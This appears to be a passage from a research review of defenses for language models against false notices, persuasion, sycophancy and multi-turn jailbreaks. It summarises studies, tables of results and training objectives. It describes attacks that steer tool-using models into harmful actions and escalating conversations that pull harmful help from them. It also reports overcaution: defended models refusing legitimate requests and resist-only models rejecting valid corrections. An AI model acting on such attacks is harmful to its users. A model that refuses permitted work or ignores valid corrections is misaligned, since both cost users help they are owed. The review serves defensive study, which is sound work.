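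The main experiment raises the same worry. Out of 100 false and 100 genuine notices, the forewarning stopped Gemini from carrying out 22 harmful actions and 41 legitimate ones. If declining to act counts as calling a notice false, Gemini's sensitivity, d′, fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, and Llama's fell from about 1.1 to 0.7. Both models became warier but no better at choosing when to act. Yet the forewarning and both prebunks improved the credibility ratings of all five models, raising their AUC by 0.02 to 0.20. The defenses would have seemed to teach discernment if only the ratings had been measured.

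Kanaan and colleagues also tried reminding each model of the rating it had just given. This lowered harmful actions by 16 points on average, no better than the forewarning. The reminder worked far better on Gemma-2-9B, cutting the rate from 83% to 56%, while the other messages had hardly any effect. At least in that model, the ratings already reflected doubt, but the model often didn't act on it without a reminder.

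### Training on false and genuine notices

Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. The right response to a genuine notice was the requested tool call. The right response to a false notice was always to take no action, say that the message shows signs of being false or a scam, and advise the user to verify it through an official channel. Only these responses served as training targets.

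A matched control got the same amount of training on genuine notices only. The researchers trained each version three times and tested it on 204 real attacks (104 false claims from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages) and 203 genuine requests. The figures below show how often the models carried out the requested action, averaged over the three runs for the trained versions.

| Model and test | Attacks, untrained | Attacks, genuine-only training | Attacks, false and genuine training | Genuine requests, untrained | Genuine, genuine-only training | Genuine, false and genuine training |
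|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

When the models rated the notice first, Llama acted on about a quarter of the attacks, down from more than three quarters, and still complied with almost as many genuine requests as before. Gemma was better protected but refused about one genuine request in six.

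The control supports the view that the false notices were responsible. Training on genuine notices alone made both models more willing to carry out attacks than before. But this control is a weak test, because its models were trained to act in every example and never to decline. A model trained on genuine notices and plain refusals of obviously harmful requests, but no false notices, would be a closer match to McGuire's supportive-only group. The experiment did not include one. The size of the benefit also depends on the baseline. In the rating-first test, Llama's rate was 70 points below the control's and 50 points below the untrained model's.

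Much of the protection disappeared without the rating question. Llama's average of 70.9% was still below the control's 97.9%, but the three runs differed so much that the 95% interval for the difference ran from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. Gemma kept more of its protection. The question probably makes a model warier of everything it reads. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation, because the training examples had no rating question either. Gemma's results fit the wariness explanation, since dropping the question nearly tripled its harmful actions but also returned its completion of genuine requests to 99%.

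The transfer to real attacks is encouraging because the researchers had generated all the training notices with language models. The transfer also occurred even though every refusal used the same stock sentence and did not explain what was wrong with the particular notice. Unlike the students in McGuire's follow-up, these models apparently did not need supporting reasons to resist new attacks.

However, the models may not have learned to detect deception. In the one training pair that Kanaan and colleagues print in full, the false notice announces a sudden closure and threatens students with losing financial aid unless they respond by five o'clock. The genuine one calmly mentions that registration for a volunteer fair is open. If most pairs differ in this way, a model could do well by refusing whatever sounds urgent. Genuine notices with tight deadlines and real penalties would be a better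 test. The original test also used the same four tools as the training, and the researchers did not check whether the models' general abilities had declined.

### Briefings on strategy and intent

Kanaan and colleagues' prebunks used a few particular examples, while Guo and colleagues tried a broader lesson. They had a language model label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then sorted the results into 13 groups of strategies, such as appeals to authority or fear. Their briefing describes the groups, how common each one is, and which tend to occur together. The reminder that persuasion does not prove a claim false was a separate, optional part.

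They first tested the briefing on GPT-4o-mini, with 240 false claims that GPT-4o had written and 40 true claims from news and official sources. All the claims concerned events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. The model rated each claim from 1 to 7 while playing 50 US adults. Without a briefing, it rated true claims 0.77 points above false ones on average. The reminder alone widened this gap to 1.00, the strategies alone to 1.61, and the two together to 2.06. An instruction to think about accuracy had no effect.

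AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82 with the strategies alone and to 0.81 with the reminder added. So the reminder moved true and false claims further apart on the scale, but it did not help GPT-4o-mini rank them. Higham and colleagues criticized rating differences for this reason.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reminder was essential. Guo and colleagues scored this model on false claims for which it said it had no factual knowledge to go on:

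| Briefing for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average rating, true claims | Average rating, false claims | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.68 |
| Strategies only | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.60 |
| Reminder only | 5.45 | 4.17 | 0.74 |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.40 | 3.44 | 0.81 |

The lesson about persuasion worked when Gemini also got the reminder. Without the reminder, the lesson made Gemini less likely to accept true claims and no less likely to accept false ones. Critics found the same failure in some of the games for people.

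The way the test claims were written may partly explain the size of the gains. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims under five sets of instructions. Four of these sets, which produced 192 of the claims, included a list of persuasion strategies to draw on. The briefing then taught the evaluator to look for strategies from the same list, which was not used to write the true claims. Falsehoods written by people without the list might be harder to catch. The two strategy briefings also included an instruction to name the strategies in a claim before rating it, so some of the benefit could come from that extra analysis.

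Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to 749 US adults, each of whom rated 20 of the claims. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 2.05 points without a briefing and 2.28 with the strategies and the reminder, a difference that could be due to chance. The full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on topics people found unfamiliar, but had almost no effect for familiar topics. People reported their familiarity after reading the briefing, which might have affected their answers, and more of them dropped out when the briefing was long.

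People's average belief in true claims stayed between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group, including the one that learned the strategies without the reminder, so they did not become more cynical. GPT-4o-mini gained 1.29 points from the full briefing, while people gained 0.23, so results from simulated adults poorly predicted how real adults would respond.

The playbook can also make falsehoods more believable. When GPT-4o used it to write false claims, simulated readers' average believability rating rose from 2.68 to 2.94. Giving readers the full briefing lowered their ratings of the generated claims by 0.60 points on average, but that test included only false claims, so the drop could reflect general suspicion.

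*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) presents intent-based inoculation, a method that directs a model's attention to an author's goals using two prompts and no training. In the first step, the model checks a text for five malicious aims, such as undermining trust in public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views, and explains each answer. In the second, it receives the text again with its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, then decides whether the text is disinformation. The warning serves as McGuire's threat and the analysis as the refutation.

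The researchers tried this on five models and compared it with three ordinary prompting methods. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are disinformation with the share of disinformation that the model catches. On English texts, the average F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778. The gains were larger for long articles than for social media posts, where a few combinations of model and prompt got worse. The gains also held for articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models were not simply remembering old fact-checks.

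In six other languages, F1 rose by about 20% on average. About half of those texts were disinformation, so a model that flagged every text would score about 0.66. French (0.611) and Russian (0.619) started below that on average, so some of their improvement could have come from flagging more texts. Estonian rose from 0.716 to 0.892 and German from 0.794 to 0.911, and these final scores are too high to be explained by flagging more texts alone.

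### What prompting and training each achieve

Prompts can clearly improve how models judge a text. They require no access to the weights, and a developer can change them as soon as a new kind of falsehood appears. The evidence that prompts improve how models act is much weaker. Guo and colleagues measured only ratings and labels, as did Modzelewski and colleagues. In Kanaan and colleagues' experiments, when ratings improved, actions merely became more cautious.

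Kanaan and colleagues also tested a prompt and training against the same real attacks, asking the rating question first. The report-style prebunk lowered the untrained Llama's rate of harmful actions from 77.5% to 56.4%, and its rate of completing genuine requests from 97.5% to 91.1%. Sensitivity stayed at about 1.2, so the prebunk made the model more cautious but no better at telling attacks from genuine requests. Training on false and genuine notices raised sensitivity to about 2.4. In Gemma, the prebunk barely changed the rate of harmful actions, while training raised sensitivity from about 0.8 to 2.0.

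Training did better than prompting in this comparison, but the comparison covers only two small models and tests a prebunk, not the forewarning that had done better on Llama. Training probably helps more because each example shows doubt leading to a refusal or trust leading to a tool call, whereas a prompt gives a reason for doubt without showing how to act on it. The genuine notices matter as much as the false ones because they penalize the model for refusing everything. Raza and colleagues' training used no true claims this way, so its gains in rejection are harder to interpret.

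When Kanaan and colleagues added the prebunk to the trained models, harmful actions fell further, to 12.9% in Llama and 7.4% in Gemma, but completion of genuine requests also fell, to 76.0% and 71.6%. They advise against combining the two defenses.

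## Can a model learn to resist persuasion without refusing correction?

In the experiments on notices and claims, nobody argued with the model. In a conversation, a user can answer the model's objections and keep pushing. Training a model to resist misleading users may also make it ignore users who have spotted a real error.

### What a one-sided test hides

Suppose researchers test three versions of a model in 200 conversations. (All numbers in this example are invented.) In 100 conversations, the model starts with the right answer and the user argues for a wrong one. In the other 100, the model starts with a wrong answer and the user argues for the right one. One version has had resist-only training, which includes attempts to mislead the model but no corrections it should accept. Another was trained on both.

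| Version | Right answers kept, out of 100 | Wrong answers corrected, out of 100 | Right at the end, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Resist-only | 95 | 10 | 105 |
| Balanced | 80 | 75 | 155 |

The resist-only model comes last when the test includes both kinds of user, behind even the untrained model, but it would come first with 95% if the test had only misleading users.

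Which model does better depends on how often users who object are wrong. Let p be the share of conversations with a misleading user. The resist-only model ends up right in 95p + 10(1 − p) percent of conversations, and the balanced model in 80p + 75(1 − p) percent. These are equal when p = 65/80, or about 0.81, so if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, resist-only training is better only when more than about four in five objections are misleading.

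### Persuasion-balanced training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) proposes persuasion-balanced training (PBT), which trains a model on both conversations where it should resist persuasion and conversations where it should be persuaded. The conversations come from two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, arguing over trivia questions.

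Each model first answers the question alone, because otherwise the second model tends to copy the first. They then take turns persuading and responding. At each turn, a model writes several replies. As persuader, it argues from logic, appeals to emotion or tries to establish its credibility. As listener, it writes one reply after being told to be receptive and another after being told to resist. Each reply starts a new branch, so one question grows into a tree of possible conversations. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

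The researchers then score every reply in the tree:

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s(y′) over all direct replies y′ to y

Here correct(y) is 1 if reply y gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A correct reply followed by two correct replies, with nothing after them, scores 3. A reply that only says "I disagree" can score well if it leads to correct answers. One drawback is that agreement ends a branch, so a reply that immediately accepts a right answer has no later replies to add to its score.

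Stengel-Eskin and colleagues made a preference pair from two alternative replies to the same message if they gave different answers, and preferred the one with the higher score. Some pairs favored resisting a wrong answer and others favored accepting a right one. Resistance pairs were more common, so the researchers dropped some to balance the two kinds. They trained each model on the preferred replies with SFT and then on the pairs with DPO.

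The comparison versions were trained on only the resistance pairs or only the acceptance pairs. The test used new trivia conversations, half with a misleading argument and half with a correct one. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model and training | Right answer kept | Wrong answer corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral-7B, accept-only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
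| Mistral-7B, resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B, PBT | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accept-only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PBT | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
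| Llama-3.1-70B, resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, PBT | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training cut the acceptance of right answers by about two thirds or more in every model, probably because the preferred reply in its data always disagrees with the other speaker, so a model can satisfy the training by disagreeing with everyone. When one resist-only model was correctly told that Martin Peters had also scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, it replied that his goal was really a German own goal. Accept-only training clearly reduced resistance in the 70B model but barely changed it in the two smaller models. When the data contains both kinds of pair, a model can't satisfy the training by always disagreeing or always agreeing.

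Resist-only training didn't even make the 70B model more resistant. In some runs the model stopped answering questions. In another test, the researchers challenged each answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but it started at 43.9%, so measuring only the drop would have made a badly damaged model look almost perfect. The PBT model scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

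PBT also helped on misinformation from other question sets. The 70B model adopted the false claim in 60.8% of cases before training and 22.7% after PBT. Resist-only training lowered the rate further, to 15.1%, though results varied widely between runs. Accept-only training raised it to 85.8%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 8B PBT model's decisions about whether to change its answer. The probabilities that the PBT model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted 95.9% of these decisions. How confident either speaker sounded had no significant effect. PBT seems to teach a model to compare the two answers and choose the more plausible one. This rule is reasonable when the model has some relevant knowledge, but it offers little protection when the model rates a falsehood as plausible. Yang and colleagues saw recent models yield to persuasion mostly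 in conversations about puzzles that the models could not reliably solve.

### DuET-PD: knowledge and safety

PBT's test conversations came from the same process as its training data. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test called DuET-PD, with longer conversations and questions about safety as well as knowledge. Of its 2,246 multiple-choice questions, 1,300 come from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering subjects such as law and physics, and 946 come from SALAD-Bench, where one option is safe and the others are harmful or misguided.

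After the model answers a question, a simulated user argues with it for three turns, defending a plausible wrong option if the model was right and the correct option if it was wrong. Every message begins by claiming that the user's option is correct. In one version the user adds nothing else, and in each of six others the user adds an appeal to logic, evidence, experts, authority, hope or fear. After each turn, the researchers ask the original question again without adding this check to the conversation.

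Tan and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2023 or 2024. After three misleading turns, GPT-4o had abandoned 51% of its right answers on knowledge questions but only 12% on safety questions. It also accepted fewer valid corrections on safety questions, 26% compared with 85% on knowledge questions. GPT-4o was therefore harder to mislead on safety, but also harder to correct on the safety questions it had got wrong.

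Elaborate arguments persuaded models less than one might expect. The seven open-weight models abandoned 76% of their right answers when the user repeated the wrong answer, and about 66% when the user made emotional appeals. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were somewhat more responsive to argument, abandoning 41% when the user cited evidence and 32% when the user only repeated the wrong answer.

### Holistic DPO

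Tan and colleagues then tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had abandoned nearly all its right answers. They trained it on half of the questions and kept the rest for testing. GPT-4o-mini wrote a good reply to each persuasive message, refuting the misleading ones and agreeing with the corrective ones. Each turn gave two preference pairs, one favoring the good reply over Llama's original reply and the other favoring the right answer when the question was asked again.

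Resist-only DPO used about 24,500 pairs from misleading conversations. Holistic DPO added about 22,700 from corrective ones. Both also included 1,124 pairs that rewarded right answers before any persuasion. The results don't include a model trained on those pairs alone, which would be the closest match to McGuire's supportive-only group. The prompt-based alternative gave the untrained model instructions to consider evidence carefully, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information.

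The table includes a resist-only version trained on a fifth of the data. The d′ values are this report's own calculations from the rates Tan and colleagues give, with accepting a valid correction counted as a hit and giving up a right answer as a false alarm.

| Llama-3.1-8B on knowledge | Right answers abandoned | Corrections accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.7% | 98.7% | 0.4 |
| Cautious prompt | 94.8% | 98.6% | 0.6 |
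| Resist-only DPO | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.4 |
| Resist-only DPO, one fifth of the data | 72.1% | 92.3% | 0.8 |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5% | 89.4% | 0.6 |

| Llama-3.1-8B on safety | Right answers abandoned | Corrections accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.2% | 71.7% | −1.0 |
| Cautious prompt | 81.1% | 87.3% | 0.3 |
| Resist-only DPO | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| Resist-only DPO, one fifth of the data | 13.6% | 64.8% | 1.5 |
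| Holistic DPO | 14.0% | 70.3% | 1.6 |

The best-known result from this work is that Holistic DPO raised Llama's accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%. This accuracy is a share of all the safety questions, including those Llama got wrong before any persuasion, and training also raised its initial accuracy from 72.0% to 89.0%. If initial accuracy had stayed at 72.0%, the improvement in resistance alone would still have raised accuracy under persuasion to about 62%.

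Llama's acceptance of valid safety corrections hardly changed after Holistic training, from 71.65% to 70.33%. But the two figures cover different questions, since only wrong initial answers need correcting. The untrained model got about 132 of the 472 test questions wrong, and the Holistic model got about 52 wrong. Those 52 were probably harder, so the comparison may understate the Holistic model's openness to correction.

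The results on knowledge questions are much weaker. Acceptance of corrections fell from 98.74% to 89.44%, and the model still abandoned nearly three quarters of its correct answers. Its d′ barely improved, so it changed its answers less often without getting much better at telling good objections from bad ones. Llama initially answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly, and the misleading and corrective users argued in the same ways. When the model can't answer a question on its own, the conversation provides little evidence of which user is right. On safety questions, it can favor whichever option looks safer, which may explain much of the difference between the safety and knowledge results.

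The smaller resist-only training set raises doubts about how much the corrective examples contributed. The model trained on its 5,404 pairs matched the resistance of Holistic DPO, which used 48,332 pairs, in both subjects. It accepted slightly more corrections than Holistic DPO on knowledge and about six points fewer on safety. The corrective examples clearly prevented the collapse in accepted corrections that came with more resist-only training, but a developer could have avoided most of that collapse by stopping early. Knowing when to stop would have required a test that included corrections, because resistance to misleading users kept improving as resist-only data increased.

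Holistic DPO also did well on safety with less training data. Trained on a fifth of the data, Llama abandoned 24.6% of its right answers and accepted 86.4% of corrections. More training made it more resistant to persuasion but reduced its acceptance of corrections to 70.3%, so choosing how much to train still involves a trade-off.

### Training on the arguments a model lost

Another way to collect training data is to see which arguments change a model's answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) put six models through up to four rounds of persuasion on yes/no questions about general facts, medicine and whether social media posts were hateful. In 9,497 cases, a model began with the right answer and then changed it. For each model, they used 400 of its own failures for training and 100 for testing. The target replies identified the user's rhetorical tactics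 and kept the original answer.

The researchers compared this training with a system prompt that told the untrained model to keep correct answers even when someone argues against them. They measured resistance as the share of test cases in which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Resistance, no defense | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
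| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved GPT-4o-mini, Mistral and the larger Qwen, but the prompt alone produced most of that gain. The two Llama models and the smaller Qwen barely improved with fine-tuning, and both Llamas did clearly better with the prompt. Training a model on its own failures therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stop failing. The Llama results are particularly surprising because Tan and colleagues had produced large changes in another Llama model using DPO and tens of thousands of preference pairs. The small dataset and the use of imitation instead of preference pairs may partly explain the Llama results. GPT-4o-mini's result is also hard to compare with the others because OpenAI's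 service handled its fine-tuning, while the researchers trained the other five models with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

None of these tests included a user with a valid correction. Every training reply kept the original answer, so GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% could mean that it had learned to recognize bad arguments or that it had learned to ignore all arguments. The results for the prompt instruction are ambiguous in the same way.

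Huang and colleagues also tested whether stating its confidence helps a model resist persuasion, as it can for people. They asked untrained models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Qwen2.5-7B's resistance fell from 61.1% to 4.9% when it judged hateful posts. Llama-3.2-3B generally became more resistant, as did Mistral on general facts and medicine.

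Fine-tuning did not always remove this weakness. Mistral's resistance dropped from 79.3% to 51.2% when it also had to state its confidence, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed near 99%. Kanaan and colleagues had found that asking models to rate the credibility of a notice made them more cautious. Asking a model to rate its own answer may instead draw attention to uncertainty about that answer.

### The model's own answer as the target

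All the methods so far need a person or another model to write good replies or decide which answers are right. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested an approach at Google DeepMind that uses the model's own answers as training targets. If a model answers a plain question well but changes its answer to agree when the user adds an opinion, its answer to the plain question can be the target in both cases.

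The simpler version is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier. The researchers first give the model a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and save its answer, y. They then create a wrapped prompt by adding a cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong option. Finally, they use SFT to make y more likely after the wrapped prompt, minimizing

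−log p(y | wrapped prompt)

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model so that its internal activations for the wrapped prompt move closer to those the original model had for the clean prompt. The loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations, measured over the text that both prompts share at the end. As a result, the model processes the question more as it would have without the user's opinion.

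Both versions use fresh targets, which helps because old example replies may follow outdated guidelines or come from a weaker model. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies by the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on ordinary exam questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, it was 89.1%.

The test measured how often a model avoided the wrong answer suggested by the user. BCT raised this rate from 67.8% to 79.5% in Gemma 3 27B and from 62.1% to 74.0% in Gemma 3 4B. ACT did about as well in both. Gemini started at 86.0%, so it had less room to improve, and BCT raised its rate to 89.2%. DPO with the same kind of self-generated answers lowered Gemini's rate to 73.0%, although it was the best method for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. BCT also made Gemini far more resistant to single messages meant to trick it into giving harmful help, but Gemini then refused more legitimate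 requests.

These results do not show whether the models would still accept corrections. Every cue in training and testing favored a wrong answer, so a model could score well by learning that whatever the user prefers is wrong. Even if training works as intended, the model learns to answer as though the user had expressed no view. That makes sense when the user only states an opinion, but a model should not ignore a user who points out an arithmetic error. Irpan and colleagues describe the cues as irrelevant information and acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much. They also tested the user's opinion within a single prompt, so the results provide little evidence about pressure over several turns.

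Consistency training also depends on the clean answer being good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right and the model always confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too, much as they do after accept-only training. Applying ACT to these models increased their sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT increased it by 10.0 points on average, but its results were mixed enough that this could be chance.

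Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and DeepMind's to how their models behaved before training. Their models were already sycophantic, so even their answers to clean prompts often contained the fault that training was meant to remove. Across the consistency methods they tried, the average increase in sycophancy was large for Llama base models and near zero for versions with ordinary chat training. A developer should therefore check the clean answers before training on them. Irpan and colleagues did this for harmful requests by keeping only the cases where the model had refused the clean version.

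### Telling evidence from insistence

A valid correction in DuET-PD may be just a user repeating the right answer. Whether a model should change its answer for that reason alone is debatable, especially since another user could repeat a wrong answer with equal conviction. A better measure of openness is whether the model responds to evidence.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether models could resist persuasion and still accept correction. If a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. If it answered wrongly, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics.

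The researchers used DPO to train four small open-weight models to resist pressure, to respond to evidence, or to do both. Training against pressure often made the models less responsive to evidence. On the fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave way to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when shown a note. Training on evidence alone had the opposite problem. In mathematics, the same model corrected its mistakes 15.0 points more often but gave way to pressure 11.7 points more often.

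Joint training worked better, though not reliably. On obscure facts, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 46.9 points less often and corrected 13.5 points more of its mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma each improved on both measures on three of the four question sets, Llama-3.2-3B on two and Qwen3-8B on one. Qwen3 had been the most resistant model before training, and training against pressure made it give way more often on all four sets. DPO had also backfired on Gemini, the most resistant model in the DeepMind study. When a model rarely gives way, the preference pairs may include too few real failures for it to learn anything useful.

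To find out why the two abilities are hard to separate, Ma and colleagues estimated which neurons contributed most when a model gave way to pressure and which contributed most when it responded to evidence. On questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same, depending on the model. The average changes in activation also pointed in similar directions. Training that weakens one response could therefore easily weaken the other. Still, joint training improved both abilities in many cases, so the overlap does not make them impossible to separate.

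All four untrained models corrected fewer mistakes on average when the same note appeared as the user's own claim. Gemma's correction rate fell from 59.8% to 44.7%. This is a problem for ordinary conversations, where corrections usually come from the user.

Some of the conflict may come from making models answer with too little reasoning. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. With enough room to reason, a model can find its own mistake when challenged, even if the challenge contains no new information. Irpan and colleagues switched off Gemini's reasoning, and Huang and colleagues read each answer from a single token, so their results may not apply to models that reason first.

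In Ma and colleagues' tests, the evidence was always sound, so a model could score perfectly on responding to evidence by accepting anything labelled as a reference note. Such a model would also change its answer for a user who invented a citation.

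## How is a model trained against escalating requests for harmful help?

Escalating requests for harmful help differ from factual disputes, where the model can compare the user's claim with its existing knowledge. The model can often supply the harmful help, and it has to detect where the conversation is heading after several harmless answers. To train a model for this, a developer needs conversations that escalate, and must decide at which turn the model should stop helping and how it should respond there.

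### Collecting the conversations

Developers usually start from a list of harmful goals, such as those in the public collections AdvBench and BeaverTails. They then need conversations that lead toward each goal. Having people write these is slow and expensive, so most projects use another language model as the attacker. Given a goal, the attacker model writes a message, reads the reply and writes the next message, typically for up to five turns. Developers can also use existing collections of these conversations, such as SafeMTData and XGuard-Train, instead of generating their own.

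A judge, usually another language model, then marks the conversations in which the model gave harmful help. These conversations are the most useful for training because they contain the replies the developer wants to make less likely. The developer also sets some goals aside for testing, so that a good result can't come from memorizing the goals used in training.

### Choosing the turn

Suppose a conversation has five turns and only the fifth openly asks for something harmful. Training a model to refuse at the first turn will make it refuse everyone who opens with that question, and most of them will have ordinary reasons for asking. But if it learns to refuse only at the fifth, it may already have provided much of the harmful content in pieces.

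Opening messages rarely give a model enough information to recognize an attack. In tests of *THRD* (2026), a defense that tracks risk over a conversation and requires no training, more than 70% of multi-turn attacks went undetected at the first turn. The simplest turn to train on is therefore the one at which the attack succeeded. A developer can also look for earlier turns after which conversations often end with the model giving harmful help. But *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports that how much a turn contributes to an attack depends on the model under attack, so the turns that matter for one model may be the wrong ones for training another.

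### Writing the reply

A flat refusal is easy to write and check. A safe alternative, which declines the harmful part and offers something the user could legitimately want, is more useful to someone with an innocent purpose. But it is harder to check, because an alternative that sounds helpful can reveal part of what the model should withhold.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma and colleagues used RL to train models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision, and then reply. In one version, the model decides either to comply or to refuse. The researchers know whether each training conversation grew from a harmful goal, so a simple rule can reward the right decision. The other version also allows a safe redirect. A harmful conversation then has two acceptable decisions, so the researchers used a judge model to score the reply instead.

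On Qwen3-8B, the version with redirects wrongly refused 16.8% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 26.4% for the refuse-only version. But the redirect version gave safe replies in only 87.6% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 93.4% for the refuse-only version. On Llama-3.1-8B, the redirect version was slightly safer and over-refused about as often. The two versions were trained with different rewards, so these results can't isolate the effect of offering alternatives.

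The written decision clearly helped. When Ma and colleagues removed it and kept the assessment, the trained Llama did worse than the original model against attacks written by people.

An invented training example, in outline, might look like this:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Conversation so far | The user has asked how door locks work and why older ones are less secure. The model has answered both questions in general terms. |
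| Latest message | The user asks how to get into a neighbor's home without anyone noticing. |
| Reply to make less likely | The model continues in the same helpful tone and gives instructions. |
| Reply to make more likely | The model declines to help with entering someone else's home and offers to explain how to choose a more secure lock. |
| Benign counterpart | The conversation opens the same way, but the user asks which lock to buy for their own front door. The right reply answers the question. |

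### Adding benign conversations

Without the benign counterpart, a model could do well in training by refusing every question about locks. It could also learn that long conversations are dangerous if all the long ones in its training data were attacks. Ma and colleagues therefore matched their benign conversations to the harmful ones in length and surface form.

Even when the harmful and benign conversations match in form, they can differ in topic. The benign ones came from UltraChat, a general collection of chatbot dialogues, and ordinary dialogues seldom touch on dangerous subjects. A model could therefore separate the two groups by topic without learning to recognize a harmful purpose. Pairs like the two lock conversations are harder to produce, but they can't be separated by topic.

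Ma and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of harmful and benign conversations. A larger share of harmful ones made the model more resistant to human attackers, but it also over-refused much more often and gave worse answers. A larger share of benign ones reduced over-refusal only slightly.

### The SFT and DPO objectives

In SFT, training adjusts the model to minimize this loss:

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎; θ)

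θ stands for the model's weights and D for the training set of |D| examples. In each example, x is the conversation up to the user's latest message, y is the target reply, yₜ is the token at position t in y, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the reply before that token. p is the probability the model assigns to the token. The first sum runs over the examples and the second over the tokens of each reply.

A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69. Training therefore mostly changes the model's predictions where it would have written something else. The loss does not include the harmful reply, so SFT makes that reply less likely only indirectly.

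DPO uses both replies:

L(θ) = −average of log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x; θ) / p(y⁺ | x; ref)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x; θ) / p(y⁻ | x; ref)] )

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the safe and harmful replies to the same conversation x. "Ref" marks a frozen copy of the model from before training, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly changes in the replies' probabilities affect the loss. The average is over all the pairs.

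Before training, both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.4, and training makes the safe reply twice as likely and the harmful reply half as likely. The expression inside σ is then 0.4 × (log 2 − log ½), or about 0.55, and the loss falls to about 0.45. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, DPO can also reduce it by making both replies less likely, as long as the harmful reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

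### Credit for the last turn or for every turn

With SFT and DPO, the model learns from whichever turns the developer selects. In RL, the developer also has to decide which of the model's replies should get credit for a good outcome.

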